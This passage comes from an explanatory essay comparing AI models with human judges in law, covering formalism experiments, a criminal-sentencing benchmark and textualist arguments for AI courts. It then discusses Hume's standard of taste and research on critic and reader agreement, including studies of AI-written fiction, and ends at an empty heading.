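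Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, whichever test applied. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that the human judges, by contrast, had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

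Posner and Saran could score the answers because the researchers had chosen a question that had an answer under each state's law. They counted any other answer as an error. That is hard to dispute under Wyoming's rule, because the accident happened in only one of the states. It is less certain under South Dakota's test because, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge who departs from the obvious reading of an open-ended test may be using the discretion it allows.

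An open-ended legal test can still have clear cases, as "vehicle" does, and this may have been one of them. But an experiment that needs an answer key can't use the cases in which, on Hart's view, the law leaves the judge a choice. A perfect score therefore shows that the models reliably apply the law where it gives an answer. It is weak evidence of how they would decide whether to let an electric scooter into the park. The comparison also put the judges at a slight disadvantage, since they normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one.

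### Law against justice

Judges often feel torn between following a rule and avoiding an unfair result. For example, a landlord may have a clear right to evict a tenant who paid a day late, even if the tenant was in hospital. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied such conflicts in six experiments with short written cases. They collected about 50,000 decisions and compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

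Katz and Zamir found that people gave some weight to both law and justice, while the models lacked the ability, or the tendency, to do so. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. So the models are formalists only under certain instructions.

Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed the models' answers very little, though it did affect people's. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider their sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people. Their answers to the same case also varied much less than people's.

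### Newer models and real sentences

These three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and short written cases leave out most of what a criminal court hears. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on criminal cases that courts in 18 countries had already decided. The models received the evidence, including recordings and images, and the relevant statutes and precedents. They had to choose the charge, the outcome and the sentence.

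For each case, law professors and practising lawyers had written three judgments. One recorded the court's decision, a second applied the statute rigidly and ignored the circumstances, and a third argued from the story of the case without proper legal support. Tu and colleagues then worked out which of the three was closest to the model's outcome and sentence. The table gives the number of cases, out of 128, in which each judgment was the closest.

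| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four models, all commercial, together missed the court's judgment 53 times. In 39 of those cases, their answer was closest to the rigid judgment. Some of the formalism that Posner and Saran measured therefore persists, but now only in a small minority of cases. The last three models, which anyone can download, mostly erred in the other direction.

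Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3.8-27B that included notes on what courts had done in comparable circumstances. The number of cases in which it came closest to the court rose from 70 to 109. Without the notes, its mistakes shifted towards the rigid judgment. This suggests that part of what a formalist model lacks is information about what courts usually do, which people can give it.

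There are two reasons for caution about the high scores. The cases were public, so a model might have recognised some of them, although the researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes. The test also counts the court's decision as correct, so a model would lose a point for spotting a court's mistake. In the accident experiment, by contrast, the researchers assessed the judges' own decisions.

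Where the law asks for a judgment of what is reasonable, models tend to agree with one another more than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with survey responses on questions such as how much notice a landlord should give and how long a traffic stop should last. The models' typical answers were often within the range of human opinion, but their answers varied far less than people's. On the landlord question, most models gave the same number, 24. A tenant might welcome such consistency, but it would also hide disagreement among reasonable people.

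Models can also disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can receive full compensation. When the user was not an attorney, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A business that asked only one of them would get consistent advice and might never learn that the other gave the opposite advice.

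### Mistakes or skill

If the judges in these experiments made mistakes, the models are better at the job. Some influences on human judges are hard to see as anything but sources of error, because they have no bearing on the verdict a defendant deserves. One is the order in which people hear the evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that this order affects legal judgments, and that even professional judges are susceptible.

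The other reading is that experienced judges know something the score doesn't measure. Posner pointed out in his lecture that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question is a good one, but it supports this reading less than it seems to. Students lack experience, which can teach a judge when a rule will do harm but can also teach bad habits.

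The accident experiment gives the second reading little support. The judges' departures from the law didn't favour the more sympathetic party, so they don't look like mercy. Those who applied the traditional rule in South Dakota may just have fallen back on a test they knew. The awards of full compensation more plausibly reflect judgment, since a judge may think it unfair that an injured person should bear the cost of a cap. But on Hart's account, a judge who ignores a valid cap for that reason has misapplied the law, however decent the motive. Dworkin might say that fairness helps determine what the law is, but he also expected judges to respect settled law.

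Katz and Zamir's results support the second reading better, because people in their study did weigh the rule against the circumstances. To separate skill from error, one could check whether experienced judges depart from the rule in the *same* cases. If they do, they may be responding to something the rule leaves out, although they could also share a prejudice. If their departures are scattered, most are probably mistakes. The large variation that Katz and Zamir found among people suggests plenty of error but doesn't rule out skill.

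Posner and Saran thought that whether the model was a better or worse judge might depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

### The textualist case for an AI judge

Textualists believe that judges should apply the words of a statute as ordinary readers understand them, without searching for what the legislature secretly intended. Kieffaber argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that a consistent textualist should want AI judges. He imagines a new democratic country in 2030 whose elected legislators write the laws and whose only judge is an AI model called Judge.AI. Before acting, a citizen can ask Judge.AI whether a plan is legal, and Judge.AI would rule the same way if the citizen were later prosecuted. The country needs no lawyers or case law.

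Kieffaber's main premise is that textualists value their method because it makes the law predictable. They give other reasons, such as democracy and legitimacy, but he thinks these come down to predictability. He argues that textualists should prefer Judge.AI because it is more predictable than any human court. Anyone who objects that its rulings might be unjust is relying on morality, which he says is not a textualist's concern. He concludes that people must be either formalists, who should welcome the machine, or moralists, who must give a complete account of the objective good.

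Kieffaber has a commercial interest in the subject. He and two co-authors wrote *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), which promotes Arbitrus, an AI system for private arbitration. They say Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. His commercial interest doesn't count against his argument, but it is a reason to treat the claim about performance as advertising.

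Kieffaber asks readers to assume that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy. But if words have what Hart called open texture, there is sometimes no accurate answer to find. Suppose a woman asks Judge.AI whether she may ride her scooter in the park, and it answers that she may not. She now knows what she may do, but the answer came from something in the model's training, because the legislature's words didn't settle the matter. Kieffaber says that a despot's rulings aren't predictable in the sense he cares about, because they depend on a whim that can change. Judge.AI's answer wouldn't change, but in a case like hers it would have no more basis in the statute than the despot's ruling.

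Formalism and objective good are also not the only options. An error theorist, who thinks there is no objective good, can still prefer courts that make exceptions because people want to live under such courts. Baseball's players and owners didn't need a theory of the good to keep human umpires and let players challenge their calls. Kieffaber could answer that citizens who want mercy should have their legislators write it into the statute. That works for an ambulance in the park, which anybody can foresee, but not for exceptions nobody has thought of.

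### Reasons on paper

Kieffaber starts with judges who have already consulted AI models about the meaning of words. In one American case, a federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit for this use. One of the two problems they describe is that models are unreliable. A small change to the model, its settings or the wording of the question can produce a different answer, sometimes one that would reverse the outcome of a case.

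The second question is whether a model's answers measure the right thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare asking a model to a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. However carefully it was run, the survey would measure what those people believe, not the sun's temperature. Similarly, a model's prediction of text may not match what speakers of the language would take a policy to mean.

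Their first criticism doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5's perfect consistency in the accident case, because the tasks are different. The accident case gave the models a legal test and a set of facts, while a dispute over "landscaping" reaches a court because the word doesn't settle it. The experiments they criticise also used earlier models, so newer ones may be more stable. Better models wouldn't by themselves answer the second criticism, which is about what counts as evidence of meaning.

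Grimmelman and colleagues also worry that fluent writing hides the absence of legal reasoning. People usually accept a judge's opinion because they take it to record how the judge worked from the sources to the result, but a model can now produce an opinion without doing that work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced judges marked several models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and one judge remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models would probably do better, but improved writing doesn't remove the danger that an opinion only looks right.

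Posner gave a related explanation in his lecture: models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges give in published opinions. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant will probably still write about precedent. A model trained on thousands of such opinions learns that precedent decides cases, and it decides them the way judges say they do. This fits the war-crimes result well. It may also explain why asking models to predict real judges made them only a little less rigid, since their training text about judges is mostly the official story.

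Posner added that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he thinks much the same of human judges, so this doesn't clearly separate the two. He still prefers people for close calls, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an AI model that never made a mistake would not be a proper judge. In the paper's thought experiment, a "syntax monster" uses only statistical patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only true answer is that patterns of letters in other documents made this ruling likely. That explains how the ruling came about but gives Tom no reason to think he owes the money. A human judge might give a bad reason,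 but it would at least be an attempt to justify the result.

One could reply that the monster's ruling would contain reasons, since it predicts the whole opinion. Tom could read that he had signed a contract and broken it, and he could check whether this was true. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that the monster predicted those reasons and did not decide on the basis of them. Whether that matters depends on what Tom wants from a court. Sound written reasons may be enough if he wants to know whether he owes the money under the law, but they aren't enough if he wants somebody to have considered his side of the case.

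It is also unclear how closely real AI models resemble the monster. The thought experiment stipulates that the monster can only predict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends the conclusion to all AI that works by finding correlations. But a physicist could describe a human judge's brain entirely in terms of particles and forces, and nobody infers from this that the judge has no reasons. Excluding AI models requires showing that a process built on correlations can't also weigh reasons, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi mostly assumes this.

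Ebrahimi Afrouzi doesn't object to every use of the monster. A newspaper could print the monster's prediction of what the critic Anna would write about Jane's new novel, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the rationale behind a review doesn't matter in the way a court's does. But it might matter to Jane, particularly if the review was bad.

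## Taste: Hume's standard and the true judge

If Anna calls Jane's novel dull and other readers love it, Jane may want to know whether Anna is wrong. No authority has set a standard for novels, so neither can look up the answer. Most people still think some critics judge novels better than others. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) tried to explain how this could be true, although he thought beauty was a feeling in the reader, not a property of the book.

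Hume wrote his explanation in a hurry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul from a planned volume, and his publisher told him that the rest was too thin to bind and sell. He wrote "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) to make the volume long enough.

### Why tastes are not all equal

Hume points out at the start of *Of the Standard of Taste* that people disagree about beauty even more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance in writing, but only because "elegance" is a word of praise. When critics discuss particular books, they turn out to mean different things by it. Hume thought that some of the agreement about morals was just as shallow. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admire the prudent hero, but Homer's Ulysses lies even when he gains nothing by it, while Ulysses's son in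 Fénelon would rather risk his life than depart from the truth.

Hume then sets out a sceptical argument. If a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, only one of the opinions is true, but none of their different feelings about a poem is mistaken, because a feeling doesn't represent anything in the poem. On this view, beauty "exists merely in the mind", and arguing about it is as pointless as arguing whether a food is really sweet or bitter.

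Hume accepts that beauty belongs entirely to feeling, but he thinks nobody can believe that all tastes are equal. To him, ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet who translated Homer and Virgil, as Milton's equal is as silly as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. People say that there is no disputing about taste when they compare works of similar merit, but they forget this principle when the gap is large.

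Hume's other example is John Bunyan, whom he thought it just as absurd to put on a level with the essayist Joseph Addison. Many more people now read *The Pilgrim's Progress* than read Addison, and some of them would think it absurd to rank Addison as high as Bunyan. So what seems obvious to one educated circle is weak evidence of merit, and Hume needs a way to correct it.

### Rules drawn from what has lasted

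Hume finds the standard of taste in admiration that lasts and spreads. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite differences in religion, government and language. A bad poet can become fashionable through influence or prejudice, but foreigners and later generations don't share the prejudice, so his reputation fades. Philosophers now call this the test of time.

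Critics can work out rules of art by studying what has pleased people in many countries and ages. Hume thought these rules rest on experience, as the rules of any practical science do. He gives few examples in the essay, but Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes one from another of his books. A painter must balance a figure, because one that looks about to topple makes people think of falls and injuries.

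Since the rules only summarise what pleases people, an unexpected pleasure can overturn them. The Italian poet Ariosto mixed comic and serious styles and kept interrupting his own stories. Hume thought readers enjoyed Ariosto in spite of these habits, for his clear expression and inventiveness. But if readers did enjoy the interruptions, critics would have to drop the rule against them, since "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults". In baseball, by contrast, the crowd's enjoyment of a pitch has no bearing on whether it counts as a ball or a strike.

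One bored reader doesn't refute a rule, however. Hume compares judging a poem to an experiment whose result is misleading unless the reader is calm, attentive and in a suitable place. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate. People take a coat's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if they believe that colour exists only in the senses. Hume wants to treat beauty the same way. If people with sound faculties mostly feel the same about a poem, their feeling shows how good it is.

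### The key in the barrel

To explain what sound faculties are, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. Both call it good, though one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when someone empties the barrel, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

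The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy of taste, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however small. They would have had it even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they could not have proved it. Hume thinks that a rule of art can prove a critic right, as the key did for the kinsmen. Suppose Anna complains that the narrator of Jane's novel explains every joke, and a friend says that this doesn't spoil the book. Anna can show him a cruder case in another book, where he agrees that explaining the joke ruined it. She can then point to the same thing on a smaller scale in Jane's novel, and he should conclude that he missed something.

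Hume changed the story to suit his argument. MacLachlan, in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, notes that in Cervantes one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody laughs at them. MacLachlan also objects that producing a rule is not much like finding a key. The key proved a minority right against the majority, whereas Hume's critic uses a rule based on what most people have enjoyed to show one person that his taste differs from theirs. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, though perhaps not of the method. A critic who is alone in disliking Jane's novel can still correct the majority by appealing to a rule that they accept in other cases.

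### The five marks

The kinsmen could taste, but a critic of novels needs more than that. Hume describes the good critic, whom he calls a true judge, by five marks:

1. Delicacy. The critic notices small beauties and blemishes, and feels the right pleasure or displeasure at them.
2. Practice. A beginner can say only whether a book pleased him as a whole, and says even that with hesitation. Practice includes rereading, because a first reading is hurried, and some showy writing pleases at first and then becomes tiresome.
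3. Comparison. The clumsiest painting has bright colours and some likeness to its subject, so a person who had never seen a better one would admire it.
4. Freedom from prejudice. Critics must forget that the author is a friend or a rival. They must also put themselves in the position of the audience the work was made for, as a modern reader of an ancient speech has to imagine the crowd that the speaker needed to win over.
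5. Good sense. The critic sees how the parts fit together, whether the characters behave consistently, and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Most people lack at least one of these qualities, so true judges are rare. Hume concludes that the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such judges, "wherever they are to be found".

True judges may be hard to find, but Hume insists that whether someone qualifies is a question of fact. People can investigate whether Anna has read many novels, whether she is Jane's rival and whether she follows a complicated plot. They may disagree about the answers, as they do about other facts. Hume also thinks good critics are useful to everyone else, because many readers who would miss a fine passage on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out, and may then point it out to others.

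### Differences that nobody is to blame for

Even perfect critics would sometimes disagree. A man may love Ovid's love poems at twenty, Horace's reflections at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Hume saw no sense in asking which age is right, since "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend", by similarity of temperament. Readers also differ over whether a single moving line makes up for twenty faults. It would be an error to condemn every kind of writing except one's favourite, but there is nothing wrong with having a favourite, and no standard can settle which one to have.

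Customs cause similar differences in taste. In one of Terence's comedies, the heroine never comes on stage, because respectable women in the ancient world stayed out of sight. Hume says that ordinary theatregoers in France or England didn't enjoy the play. Someone with more learning can make allowances for the custom, but still won't enjoy the play as much as the Romans did.

This seems to conflict with the requirement that critics forget their "peculiar circumstances". Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, suggests a solution. Critics who take up the position of the intended audience come to feel pleasure where that audience would. Their temperament and culture then affect how strong the pleasure is, but don't turn it into displeasure. So two fair critics may differ over how warmly to praise a poem, but not over whether it deserves praise. This fits Hume's remark that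 innocent differences mostly affect the degree of approval or blame.

### Old manners and bad morals

Hume thinks readers are too fussy if they are shocked that Homer's princesses fetch water and his kings cook their own dinner. He asks whether we should throw out portraits of our ancestors because of their ruffs. But when a poet describes cruelty or other vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval, Hume counts it as a real flaw in the poem. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he writes.

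Old theology doesn't bother Hume, because people change their theories easily and can enter into ones they don't hold. But moral feelings come from long habit, and changing them takes "a very violent effort". He does object to religion that has turned into bigotry, and complains of two admired French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, that present hatred of other faiths as heroism.

Homer's audience presumably admired his heroes, and a true judge is supposed to take up the audience's position. Kwok credits the philosopher Michelle Mason with putting this problem as a dilemma. Either critics set aside their own morals to judge the poem, which Hume says they shouldn't do, or they keep them and are prejudiced by his definition.

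Hume might answer that a reader who is confident of his moral standard is right not to change it to please a poet. But the Parisians who applauded *Athalie* were presumably confident too, so confidence can't show which audience is right. Hume needs another reason to prefer his moral feelings to theirs, and he doesn't give one in the essay. An error theorist can accept the weaker claim that a poem's moral outlook affects how much people enjoy it, because that is a fact about readers and holds whether or not there are any moral facts.

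### The circle

Critics of the essay have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle*, states the charge in three steps:

1. Good works are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones with the five marks.
3. Critics with the five marks are the ones who approve good works.

If this is all Hume offers, we have to know which critics are good to find out which works are good, and vice versa.

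Kivy replied that the circle is real for only two of the marks, practice and comparison. We must know which works are beautiful before we can tell whether a critic has practised on them and compared them. But we can recognise the other three marks outside art. Good sense is ordinary intelligence, and someone who is fair in a moral dispute is probably fair about a poem. For delicacy, Kivy relied on an earlier essay in which Hume connected delicate taste with strong emotional reactions to life in general, so that a person's reactions to events would be evidence of their taste.

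Kivy is convincing about good sense and fairness but less so about delicacy. Windsor points out that Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a comfort to people whom life upsets too easily, which suggests that such people don't already have one. Being easily upset is also different from noticing things, since a man who weeps at every misfortune may not see that a painter has made a hand too large.

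Windsor thinks that Hume has a better way out. Practice and comparison require many works of different quality, not good works in particular, since a critic who had studied only masterpieces would be poorly placed to say how bad a bad book is. And the test of time identifies some good works without relying on true judges. Critics can draw rules from those works and use the rules to show who has delicacy. For example, almost everyone admires Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, including people who have never noticed that one disciple's receding hand is too big. A viewer who notices the hand, and can appeal to a rule about proportion that the others accept, has shown more delicacy than they have.

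This breaks the circle only if works can pass the test of time without experts deciding which ones do. Caravaggio is an awkward example, because his reputation sank in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the twentieth, when the critic Roberto Longhi championed him. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who first drew attention to a painting if general and lasting approval followed. That is partly right, because critics' support isn't enough by itself, and the public soon forgot many works they championed. But museums and schools choose which works people see, and people tend to like what they have learned to admire. Windsor also admits that Hume's proven masterpieces come from a narrow classical tradition, which is poor evidence for what Hume called "catholic and universal beauty".

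### Whether the marks are the right ones

Kivy thought Hume had escaped the circle but faced an endless regress. Suppose Smith and Jones disagree about a poem. Smith cites a critic who praised it, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. To say that someone has good sense is partly to describe him and partly to approve of him. So the dispute about the poem's value has become a dispute about the critic's, and settling that one may raise another.

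Windsor replies that people can check whether a critic reasons well without approving or disapproving of anything. But it is harder to say why reasoning well makes someone a better judge of poems. Hume answers that everybody values good sense and freedom from prejudice, but Windsor doubts that everybody values them in every kind of critic. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to show good sense, and the art critic Clement Greenberg famously refused to study a painting before judging it. Other philosophers have suggested additions to Hume's list of a good critic's qualities. For example, Víctor Durà-Vilà argues that a critic sometimes needs the courage to defend a work that most people despise.

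Windsor proposes that there are many worlds of taste, each with its own shared feelings and perhaps its own marks of a good critic. On this view Milton is still better than Ogilby, because both wrote for the same world, but there may be no answer to whether a good epic is better than a good dance track. Hume would lose his claim about human nature in general but could still hold that some people judge epics better than others do.

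### Rules or verdicts

Hume describes the standard of taste as "a rule" or "at least, a decision", and scholars still dispute which he settled on. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four standards in the essay: rules, decisions, an ideal spectator and the test of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Costelloe takes the rules to be the real standard. That reading makes it hard to see why Hume spent so much of the essay on critics.

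Windsor holds that the judges' verdicts are the standard and that the rules help people recognise who is qualified to give them. Rules aren't enough because each covers only one feature. A critic who sees that a hand is too big can weigh it against everything else to judge how good the painting is overall. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) prefers verdicts for a different reason, which is that they take in the blameless differences among the judges. A panel could then include both the young man who loves Ovid and the older one who prefers Tacitus without having to agree on everything.

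Galgut's *Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (2012) argues that Hume's true judges resemble judges in certain common-law traditions, where rules build up gradually from precedents. Windsor quotes Galgut as saying that the verdicts of true judges largely "constitute" the rules of art. Windsor objects that this brings back the circle, because the judges can't be the source of the rules if we need the rules to identify the true judges.

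Galgut's comparison can survive this objection if the rules and the judges come from different times. The verdicts of past critics could supply the rules by which people now test a new critic, much as earlier precedents bind a court. The process would still have to start with something other than critics, which could be the test of time. But critics, unlike courts, can't give final rulings, so if two of them disagree about Jane's novel, Jane can go on believing the one who liked it.

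### Why anyone should care

Suppose Sam loves thrillers and finds Milton tedious. He accepts that true judges exist and that they enjoy Milton. He may still ask what that has to do with him, just as Foot's man who doesn't care about others can ask why he shouldn't steal. In a 2002 paper, the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's essay.

Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarises Levinson's answer as the view that a work's value lies in its power to give rewarding experiences to people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time. Such people get more out of art than Sam does. If he wants more rewarding experiences, their enjoyment is evidence of which works offer them, and he has a reason to train his taste. The advice depends on what he wants, like Foot's advice to a man who wants a job. If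 Sam is content with thrillers, Levinson has shown that he is missing something but hasn't given him a reason to train his taste.

Sam has reason to hesitate even if he wants more. Hume says inferior work gives pain to people who are used to the best, so training might take away the pleasure Sam now gets from thrillers. Hume thought a fine taste was always worth having, but he was hardly neutral. Sam also can't be sure the training would work on him. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people's characters and life histories shape what they appreciate, so we can seldom know how a better-trained version of ourselves would respond to a given work.

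Levinson later raised the further worry that people who perfected their taste would all have the same preferences and lose part of their individuality. His favourite reply was that they could still choose differently among equally great works. Riggle doubts that such choices reveal much about who a person is, but he also doubts that the worry counts against the ideal. Someone may have practical reasons to keep a false belief, even though believing only truths is better as far as knowledge goes. Similarly, Sam might have good personal reasons to keep his odd tastes even if they are not good taste.

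### Truth that depends on responses

It is unclear whether a verdict of taste can be true. Hume held that a feeling represents nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on his view even the worst critic says nothing false. But Hume also writes that a defective faculty produces a sentiment that "may be pronounced erroneous".

One way to reconcile these is to read "beautiful" as a word like "brittle". A vase can be brittle even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if dropped. In the same way, a poem might be beautiful because it would please suitable readers in the right conditions, even if none has read it. Levinson and others take this to be Hume's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt this reading, one being that Hume denied that anyone could infer a thing's beauty before feeling it.

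The dispute about Hume's meaning makes little difference to whether critics can be mistaken. Whatever "beautiful" means, the claim that practised, fair-minded and attentive readers would enjoy Jane's novel is either true or false, unless such readers would divide over it. This is a claim about human psychology and requires no value outside human beings. If Anna read the book once on a noisy train, or envies Jane, her verdict may well be wrong in this sense. She could be wrong even if every critic in London agreed with her, because they might all share a prejudice that later readers will lack.

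A whole society can be wrong for a time about which novels are good, but not about what counts as good manners in that society. If suitable readers in every age had read a novel carefully and disliked it, however, they could not all be wrong. If human minds had been different, people would have found different books beautiful. Truths about which books are good are therefore weaker than the truth that diamonds are made of carbon, but they are enough to make some critics better than others.

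Hume's standard also has gaps. A twenty-year-old and an older reader may rate a novel about growing old differently without either being mistaken, and in that case there is no fact about exactly how good it is. The size of the gaps depends on how much practised critics agree, which researchers can measure.

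## How far critics agree, and how AI critics compare

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, so it works only if good critics mostly agree. A reliable critic should also judge a book much the same way if she rereads it after forgetting her first opinion.

### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of AI and copyright, also measured how much readers agreed. In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs and several AI models imitated famous authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and picked the better written. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members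 of the public. Three of the writers and at least 19 members of the public judged each pair.

Raw agreement would be misleading, because two readers who choose by tossing coins still agree half the time. The researchers therefore used a statistic called κ (kappa), which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for coin-tossers and 1 for readers who always agree. On writing quality, κ was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If a group's choices split evenly between the two kinds of excerpt, chance agreement is 50%, and so:

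- trained readers agreed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 70% of the time
- general readers agreed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 54% of the time

The reported odds imply that the trained readers picked the AI excerpt only about 27% of the time. This uneven split raises chance agreement from 50% to 61%, so the same κ means that two trained readers agreed about 77% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that the general readers did have real taste, even though they agreed with each other only 54% of the time, compared with 70% for the trained readers. Suppose that one excerpt in each pair is better, and that each reader picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two readers agree if both pick it or both miss it, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The trained readers' rate of agreement then requires p to be about 0.82, and the general readers' rate requires about 0.64. A majority of three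 trained readers would find the better excerpt about 91% of the time, and a majority of 19 general readers about 90% of the time. If both groups had been looking for the same thing, their overall preferences should therefore have matched. Instead, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned towards the AI's.

The two groups probably had different standards. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division in five collections of stories rated by 101 people. They estimated which measurable features best predicted each reader's preferences, and the readers fell into two clusters. Most lay readers gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and most experts to the development of themes and changes in emotional tone. This fits Windsor's many worlds of taste fairly well. Hume might answer that the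 lay readers are beginners, who admire showy writing because they haven't yet tired of it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts, the trained readers about 58% of the time and the general readers about 70%. On quality, κ rose to 0.67 among the trained readers but reached only 0.12 among the general readers. The trained readers were apparently responding to differences in the writing itself, not just sharing a dislike of machine clichés, because they agreed more after fine-tuning had removed most of those clichés. A detector that had caught 97% of the AI excerpts now caught 3%.

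There are two reasons for caution. The trained readers' agreement (κ) fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54, when they judged which excerpt better captured the author's style. They also came from similar programs, so they may have learned to like what their teachers like, much as dog-show judges may learn to see dogs as their examiners do.

### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether expert judges score the same wine consistently. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them. Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. About 10% kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from Bronze to Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

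This result is awkward for Hume, who illustrated delicacy of taste with a story about wine. He could reply that a true judge needs a fresh palate, and that a palate may not stay fresh through 30 glasses. But the competition awards its medals based on tastings like these, so a single judge's Gold depends a good deal on luck. The same test is harder to run on critics of novels, because they would recognise the book.

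A panel's averaged judgments are more reliable than those of its individual members. *TasteBench*, a benchmark for predicting how foods taste, reports agreement among its panelists of only 0.077 on Krippendorff's α, a statistic that works much like κ. Yet when the researchers split the panel in half and averaged each half's rankings, the reliability was 0.825. Individual quirks partly cancel out, which is a good reason to look for Hume's standard in a joint verdict. But the judges have to form their opinions separately. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the novelist Rebecca Makkai's remark that book-prize judges usually communicate, and that it matters who can sway the others.

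Agreement also depends on what the critics are comparing. The same paper cites a 2004 study that found extremely high agreement about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories, which presumably varied a lot in quality. Critics agree less about professional work. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a κ of 0.39 for structure and 0.27 for coherence in expert judgments of short stories. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached only 0.19. Annotators agreed much better, with an α of 0.72, on whether the humour in a video was dark or ordinary. It seems easier to agree on what kind of joke something is than on how good it is.

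The story judgments came from 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports that experts agree moderately on each test and strongly on the total score. Critics can therefore agree that a story is good while disagreeing about why. This supports the view that Hume's standard of taste lies in verdicts rather than rules.

### What AI critics have scored

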